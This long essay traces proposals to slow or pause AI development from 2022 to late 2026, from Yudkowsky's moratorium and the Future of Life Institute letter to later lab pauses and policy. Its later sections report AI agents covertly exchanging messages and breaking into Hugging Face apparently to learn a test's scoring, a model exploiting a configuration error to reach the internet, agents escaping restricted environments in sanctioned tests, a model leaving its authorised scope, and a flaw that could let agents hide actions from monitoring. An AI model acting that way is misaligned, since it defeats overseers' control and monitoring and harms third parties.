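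Yudkowsky had changed his mind slightly about the public. Friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they tended to answer "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was a saner reaction than he had met in twenty years of talking to the industry. In an interview the day after his Time article came out, he explained that he had assumed a halt had no popular support and might have been wrong. It seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to say what ought to be done.

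He had come to think a halt was worth asking for, but he still did not expect one. In a note he added on 31 March, he wrote "no, I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted" and said he expected everyone to die.

The interviewer asked Yudkowsky why he didn't save public support for a more dangerous system, such as a GPT-6. He answered that nobody had been able to predict how quickly capabilities would grow, and that by then AI might have spread so widely that stopping would be harder. Starting from a more capable system would also leave less room for algorithms to improve before they became dangerous. This was the opposite of Mauricio's advice to save the slowdown for later.

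Yudkowsky also did not expect a few years to be enough to solve alignment. He hoped to use the time to make people more intelligent, and so more likely to solve it. He had therefore considered exempting AI systems trained only on biology, but he dropped even that exemption from his demand in case it complicated matters.

Yudkowsky's falling ceiling on training computation could not hold for the thirty years he had in mind if algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. The computation needed for a given performance would halve 45 times, so governments would have to lower the ceiling by a factor of about 35 trillion. Progress would presumably slow by an unknown amount once researchers had no large clusters for experiments. The *Time* article does not propose a ban on research into better algorithms, so it falls short of the complete halt he had described in 2022.

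### What was new in 2023

| Proposal | Who is to act | What is slowed | For how long | Main reason | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lc, April 2022 | Volunteers, and the researchers they persuade | AGI research at leading labs | No set term | Alignment research may fail | Persuasion |
| Larsen and colleagues, November 2022 | Alignment researchers and labs | Work on dangerous models, and publication | No set term | More time for alignment research | Safety tests, common standards, promises by labs |
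| Grace, December 2022 | Researchers, labs, funders, governments and the public | AI in general, risky lines of work, or categories not yet shown to be safe | No set term, or until safe | AI might kill everyone | Social norms, payment, publishing rules, regulation |
| Samuel, March 2023 | Companies, governments and the public | The general pace of AI | No set term | Extinction, present harms, and time to adapt | Stigma, publishing rules, regulation, diplomacy |
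| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Labs, or governments if labs fail to act | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | A verifiable pause, then a government moratorium |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Governments | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Everyone would die | Chip tracking, limits on computing power, airstrikes |

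The 2022 texts already contained much of the 2023 case for a pause, including common safety standards, chip regulation and the precedent of Asilomar, which the institute also used.

Nobody in 2022 had turned the idea of slowing AI into a demand that a lab could meet or refuse. lc wanted an organisation to work out what to ask for, and Grace listed eleven ways to slow AI without choosing one. The 2023 letter named a well-known system and set a date by which people could see whether anyone had complied. That made it easy to sign and report on, even though the threshold was vague. One of Grace's readers had warned that a limit on training runs would push researchers towards better algorithms, and the letter included nothing to prevent this.

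Most of the 2022 proposals depended on persuading people inside or near the labs, though Grace had included governments among the possible actors and Mau had urged Larsen and colleagues to take governments more seriously. In 2023 the institute asked governments to step in if the labs failed to stop, and Yudkowsky did not rely on the labs at all.

lc's comparison with Israel and Iran had also taken a more literal turn. lc had used it to argue for talking researchers out of their jobs. Yudkowsky now cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent for attacking a data centre.

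### Whether Grace's essay led to the letter

In her acknowledgements, Grace thanked Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, both of the Future of Life Institute, for discussion or encouragement, so they had been in touch with her about the essay before 22 December 2022. But the 28 people she named also include Shah and Barnett, who criticised parts of her case, so being on the list doesn't imply agreement. Aguirre and Tallinn may also have influenced her at least as much as she influenced them.

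According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI organisations, whom it did not name. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign. The letter cites twelve works of research to support its claim that AI poses serious risks, but none of the 2022 proposals for slowing AI is among them.

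The Future of Life Institute could also have found the idea elsewhere. OpenAI had recently written that at some point the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The institute quoted this in its letter and replied, "That point is now." It did not need Grace to remind it of Asilomar either, since the letter begins by citing the Asilomar AI Principles. Human cloning, which the letter mentions as a technology that society has paused, is also on Grace's list, but it is such an obvious example that the institute could easily have chosen it independently.

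ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain the timing of the open letter far better than the 2022 proposals do. The Future of Life Institute's letter set its limit at GPT-4 and complained of a race that had got out of control in "recent months". Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, presented the letter in the same issue as the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's account of the model's risks. Samuel began with the launch of Bing's chatbot and described Google and Baidu rushing to release theirs. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about seeing GPT-4 do well in standardised tests on the day a child, Nina, lost her first tooth. Without these products, the same letter would have had a much smaller audience and no familiar system to use as a limit.

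But the products don't explain why alarmed people asked for a pause and not just a new regulator. By March 2023 the safety community had spent nearly a year publicly debating whether to slow AI development, which probably made a pause easier to propose. A reader of a draft of Grace's essay later wrote in a review of it that people around them had taken up strategies for slowing AI. That is some evidence that opinion shifted among people near Grace, but it doesn't connect the shift to the letter.

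Grace's essay had a clearer effect on how people discussed the letter after its release. Samuel was the guest on WNYC Studios' *Tech Leaders Say It's Time to Hit 'Pause' on AI*, a radio programme about the letter. *EA Anywhere Discussion*, an announcement for an effective altruism group, mentions the letter and lists Samuel's article as preparatory reading. Many people who wanted to know whether a pause made sense therefore encountered Grace's arguments, sometimes without her name. Later in 2023, Grace herself argued against the race objection for a general audience in an essay for TIME.

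### The first reactions

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on the open letter, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced the support of its founder, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Two days later the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, claimed signatures from more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. The total eventually passed 31,000.

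Some of the early signatures were false. The letter had spread on social media before the institute meant to release it, and people signed it in others' names without their knowledge. *On the FLI Open Letter*, a survey of the responses, mentions a halt to new signatures while the institute dealt with the problem.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published its report. The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs wanted to pause but felt they couldn't while their competitors continued. The only evidence it offered was the labs' public statements about risk, and Karnofsky later rejected this view.

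People outside the safety community complained that the letter fed AI hype or distracted from existing harms. The institute answered that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and that labs were openly trying to build AGI whether or not people called it hype. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* was more favourable, and describes the letter as a milestone in bringing fear of extinction from AI to mainstream attention.

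On LessWrong, several people wanted the pause but disliked the demands attached to it, and one of them would have signed a narrower letter. Others objected that six months was too short to develop the safety techniques the institute had in mind. In the *FLI open letter* discussion, a defender replied that even if no lab stopped, scientists, politicians and journalists could now cite a public statement by experts whenever they raised the subject.

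Yudkowsky's article caused a fiercer argument. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant feared that the proposal would fail and lose the community credibility with people who wanted both alignment and the benefits of AI. Another had tested this by sending the article to four friends with no connection to the field. The first found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts took the possibility seriously, it made sense to slow down drastically. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. The sample was tiny, but the reactions give some support to Grace's view that ordinary people are easier to persuade than her colleagues supposed. Within days, a reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

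The proposed airstrikes disturbed critics most. Some readers took Yudkowsky to be proposing nuclear attacks, which he denied. He meant that countries should be prepared to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He also objected to people describing this as a call for violence, arguing that every law and treaty ultimately rests on lawful force. Participants in the debate cited Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a wider war. But one participant pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

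One critic thought the plan made sense for someone who gave AI a 99% chance of causing doom but was insane for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Others on LessWrong considered a 10% risk enough to justify treating large training runs like nuclear programmes. Suppose enforcement would halve the risk of extinction, and a nuclear war is half as bad as extinction. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 20% should then accept enforcement only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 20 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 99% should accept almost any chance of war. Whether enforcement would stay below the 20-point limit depends on what other governments would do. The critic imagined America bombing China repeatedly, whereas the plan's defenders imagined a large coalition confronting a small country that would give in to diplomacy or sanctions before any bombing.

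### The autumn debate on a pause

In September 2023, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum held an organised debate about whether a pause was a good idea. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued against one, partly on the ground that alignment research had gone badly before researchers had capable models to study. It also opposed even an effective global pause, arguing that enforcement would require a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny, itself an existential catastrophe.

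By 2023, some people feared that a delay might never end, whereas one of the main worries in 2022 had been that any delay would be too short to matter. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would place legal restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and held back its spread for more than ten years. He cited Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite moratorium as a sign that some people wanted this.

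Grace knew of the fear of a permanent halt before she published her essay. It sounded so wild to her that she thought she must be missing too much of the reasoning to answer it usefully, and she expected any delay to be finite by default. Barnett's estimate is a guess, but the proposal to track every GPU and bomb data centres makes the fear easier to understand. The fear applies much less to the six-month pause, which would end unless people renewed it.

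A commenter who disagreed with *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* complained that it argued against a proposal few people were making. But the commenter agreed that an immediate, temporary pause could not yet be monitored, let alone enforced, even if most parties consented. Supporters and opponents of slowing AI were quite close on this point. The letter had asked for an immediate, verifiable pause, although no one had yet built the means to verify one.

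The participants disagreed more about what the public would accept. In a related discussion on the same forum, one person thought ordinary people were already willing to support a pause. This person believed effective altruists kept working on technical and policy solutions out of habit, having assumed for so many years that the public couldn't understand the risks.

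## 2023 to 2026: which of the 2022 expectations held

Much of the 2022 argument rested on predictions about how labs, AI researchers, governments and the public would behave. By early December 2026, events had at least partly tested five of them. But because nobody organised a slowdown in 2022 and the leading labs kept building for the next four years, these events can't show what would have happened if the labs had stopped.

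### The distance between leaders and followers

Yudkowsky had expected that if the most careful labs held back, others would reach the same point a year or two later. No leading lab has stopped for long enough to test this. Analysts can instead measure how far the followers trail leaders that are still advancing, usually by counting the months since the leading models first scored as well as the best follower does now.

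Many of the followers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best of these had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

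In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested how well two Chinese open-weight models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests used 70 short tasks and simulated computer networks. The better model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. For open models released in the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability, based on a newer Chinese model and different tests.

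Analysts disagreed about whether the gap was closing. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. He was comparing scores on a single benchmark, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. A small difference in scores can take many months to close, so his figure is compatible with the estimates of the gap in months. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might grow to nine months.

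Most of these gaps are shorter than the year or two Yudkowsky had in mind. However, they describe followers who have somebody to follow. Suppose a follower is L months behind, and a dangerous system is x months ahead of the leader at the leader's usual speed. If the leader stops, the follower needs about L months to draw level. After that it has to find its own way, at a fraction s of the leader's old speed. The dangerous system then arrives later than it otherwise would have by

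L + x(1/s − 1) months.

With a lag of seven months and a dangerous system two years away, the delay is seven months if the follower can maintain the leader's speed on its own, 15 months at three-quarters of that speed, and 31 months at half. The measured lag is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the delay, unless the follower speeds up, for example by hiring the leader's staff.

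Nobody has measured s, but by 2026 there was some evidence that it was below 1. In *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez put China about six and a half months behind the United States and argued that it could not keep up without American help. The United States had roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. After the United States tightened the rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese firms, the developer of the GLM models postponed releases, according to Tom's Hardware. American labs were also making it harder to train other models on the outputs of their own, a shortcut known as distillation. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it.

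This supports lc's view that weaker developers depend on a few leaders. The dependence may not last, since DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips. It also protects a leader less from rivals in its own country, who can buy the same chips. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leading American lab stopped alone, another would probably overtake it well before a Chinese lab caught up.

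### The reaction of AI researchers

Byrnes had feared that attempts to slow AI would make AI researchers see the safety community as an enemy. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which prompted a wide discussion of whether to slow AI progress so that alignment research could catch up. In September, Amodei used the letter's title for an essay calling for slower progress.

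The discussion inside the labs continued into the autumn. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises what more than two dozen people familiar with it told the news site Axios. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. The options under debate included keeping future models inside the labs and halting the training of more advanced ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly supported a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways to control them exist.

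In 2022 it would have been hard to imagine so many lab employees signing such a letter. It shows that many AI researchers could hear the case for slowing down without treating its advocates as enemies. The signers were not a random sample, though, so the letter doesn't show what the rest of their colleagues thought.

Byrnes's prediction also concerned accusations from outsiders, whereas the signatories were insiders who by 2026 had watched their own systems misbehave. So an accusatory campaign in 2022 might still have gone as badly as he feared.

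The letter is also relevant to the objection that lc's campaign would drive out the most worried researchers first. If many of them had left, fewer employees could have signed it in 2026. The letter cannot show whether their departure would have delayed AI enough to make up for this.

### What the lab leaders did

Grace guessed that a decent slowdown would follow if the ten most relevant lab leaders came to see AI risk as a massive problem. In early 2026, Anthropic moved away from a slowdown. Semafor reported in February that the company had removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

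This exposed a weakness in Grace's suggestion that labs decide in advance when to pause. A lab can easily withdraw a promise to itself as the conditions for pausing get closer.

The mood changed after July. OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seemed to METR that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

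On 18 August OpenAI announced its first pause. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. According to Axios, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

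The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, along with most internal use of them. It then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

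OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new Astra than originally planned.

Anthropic's main delay followed when Amodei announced, in a passage StanislavKrym quotes, that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei said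 he would extend the delay if the security work was not satisfactory by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

| Lab and date | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Release of Mythos, then its most capable model | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy | Two weeks |
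| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training, evaluation and most internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
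| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model |

Holding back a release does not slow AI by Brundage's definition, so the delays to Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra don't count on their own. The training pauses do count, but they probably had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continued in the meantime. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

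The 14-day rule may matter more. Anthropic will wait two weeks before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. In the model, keeping to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all leading companies. Lifland estimated that this would delay the two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement.

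Outsiders also had trouble checking what Anthropic had done. The prospectus for its stock market listing disclosed a delay of more than a month, but in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical software engineer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The engineer believes that something was postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had meanwhile kept releasing commercial products on schedule.

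This problem left the 2023 letter without a way to verify its pause. Amodei proposed to address it with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with access much like an employee's, who would check a company's practices and report incidents. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. Such access can reveal problems a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

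### Why belief in the danger was not enough

Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016 and helped found Anthropic because of them, but for years he thought the right response was to build powerful AI carefully and set an example for other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he changed his mind about speed because AI had been accelerating its own development since about that summer and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave.

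His history is evidence that persuading lab leaders of the risk is not enough, because a leader can accept the danger and still think his own company should be at the front. But Grace's guess did not get a full test, because she had imagined ten leaders becoming convinced, and in 2026 lab leaders disagreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier". ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

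In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, managers carry on despite worrying evidence because rivals are close behind. That fits these events fairly well, except that OpenAI did stop for 11 days before carrying on. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they were making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

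Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and said the limits could rise as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They favoured measuring progress with perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, and other tests. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree on one. Amodei thought only a law could ensure everyone complied.

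Amodei also took a side in the 2022 argument about when to slow down, and his position is close to Mauricio's case for saving the delay until researchers had better systems to study. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared studying the alignment of the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that with the models of 2026, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

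The events of 2026 only partly support Mauricio's case. Labs had more dangerous behaviour to study and recognised a reason to stop, but their training pauses lasted between 11 days and a planned six weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei thought valuable. People who had advised waiting for a better moment could not count on a long pause when that moment came.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted, with hardly any argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

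### Governments and the race

The expectation that governments would race regardless of what anyone said held up well in the United States. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In late September 2026, after OpenAI stopped training its best models for the second time, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

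On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

The United States and China also began to talk. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about advanced AI. In 2022 Alexander thought an agreement with China would be really hard to get. These steps are much smaller than the agreement he had in mind, since neither limits what anyone may train, but they suggest the two governments could discuss the danger while competing.

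The US government was more willing to slow AI development in China than at home. Its chip restrictions aim to slow a rival, as Szilárd's secrecy about fission research did. Such measures could make a later American slowdown easier, because a longer lead would let the US slow down more without falling behind. They could also make China less willing to cooperate, and nothing that happened in 2026 settles which effect is larger.

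The race objection persisted among people who wanted to slow down. Amodei rejected a pause because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He hoped for an extra year or two, but he thought American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. To get that much time safely, America would need either a larger lead or Chinese cooperation. He proposed export controls to extend the lead and negotiations to seek cooperation.

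*America First*, a Substack essay written in response to the employees' letter, asks whether the United States could slow AI development on its own, since no other country can produce a frontier model. It probably could for a few months. Lifland thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead was much shorter than that.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out "Plan A", which proposes a slowdown through an international deal. Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and would try to slow China down. The aim was to keep anyone from building AI that threatens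 human survival until people knew with high confidence how to do it safely.

The opening move resembles the unilateral American slowdown that Grace called a wild proposal in 2023. No government has tried it. The claim that China would race regardless of what America did has not been tested directly either, because America never slowed down enough.

### Public opinion and visible accidents

Grace's impression that ordinary people were easy to persuade fits the polls. In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still about 50% in 2025.

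The timing suggests that ChatGPT did more than any campaign to change people's minds, since most of the change came in the year after its release and later warnings added little. Concern is a much weaker commitment than support for a particular law. Someone who tells a pollster they worry about AI may be thinking about jobs or false information, and may not vote on the issue.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The proposed ban was closer to Grace's idea of a halt that lasts until the work is safe than the six-month pause had been. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher, signed the statement, and so did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. A poll the institute released at about the same time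 found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development to continue as it was. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion, but the margin is large.

These polls all came before the Hugging Face attack, so they cannot show whether a visible incident changed public opinion. The attack did change what some companies did. OpenAI cited it as a reason for concern when announcing its first pause, and Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress. By April 2022, one LessWrong participant had stopped assuming that minor disasters would make AGI easier to slow, but for the labs that assumption turned out to be at least partly right.

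Stein-Perlman had worried that a warning might convince people that AI was powerful but not that it was dangerous. Investors seem to have reacted in roughly that way. On 19 November, four months after the attack, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, according to UA.News. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning that Amodei's announcement of the six-week training delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the rise, but there was no sign that the delay had deterred investors.

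The attack also did little damage, and nobody was hurt. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident of that size would put far more pressure on governments than the one in July did. But anyone relying on such an accident to slow AI development has to hope that the world could recover from one large enough to change policy.
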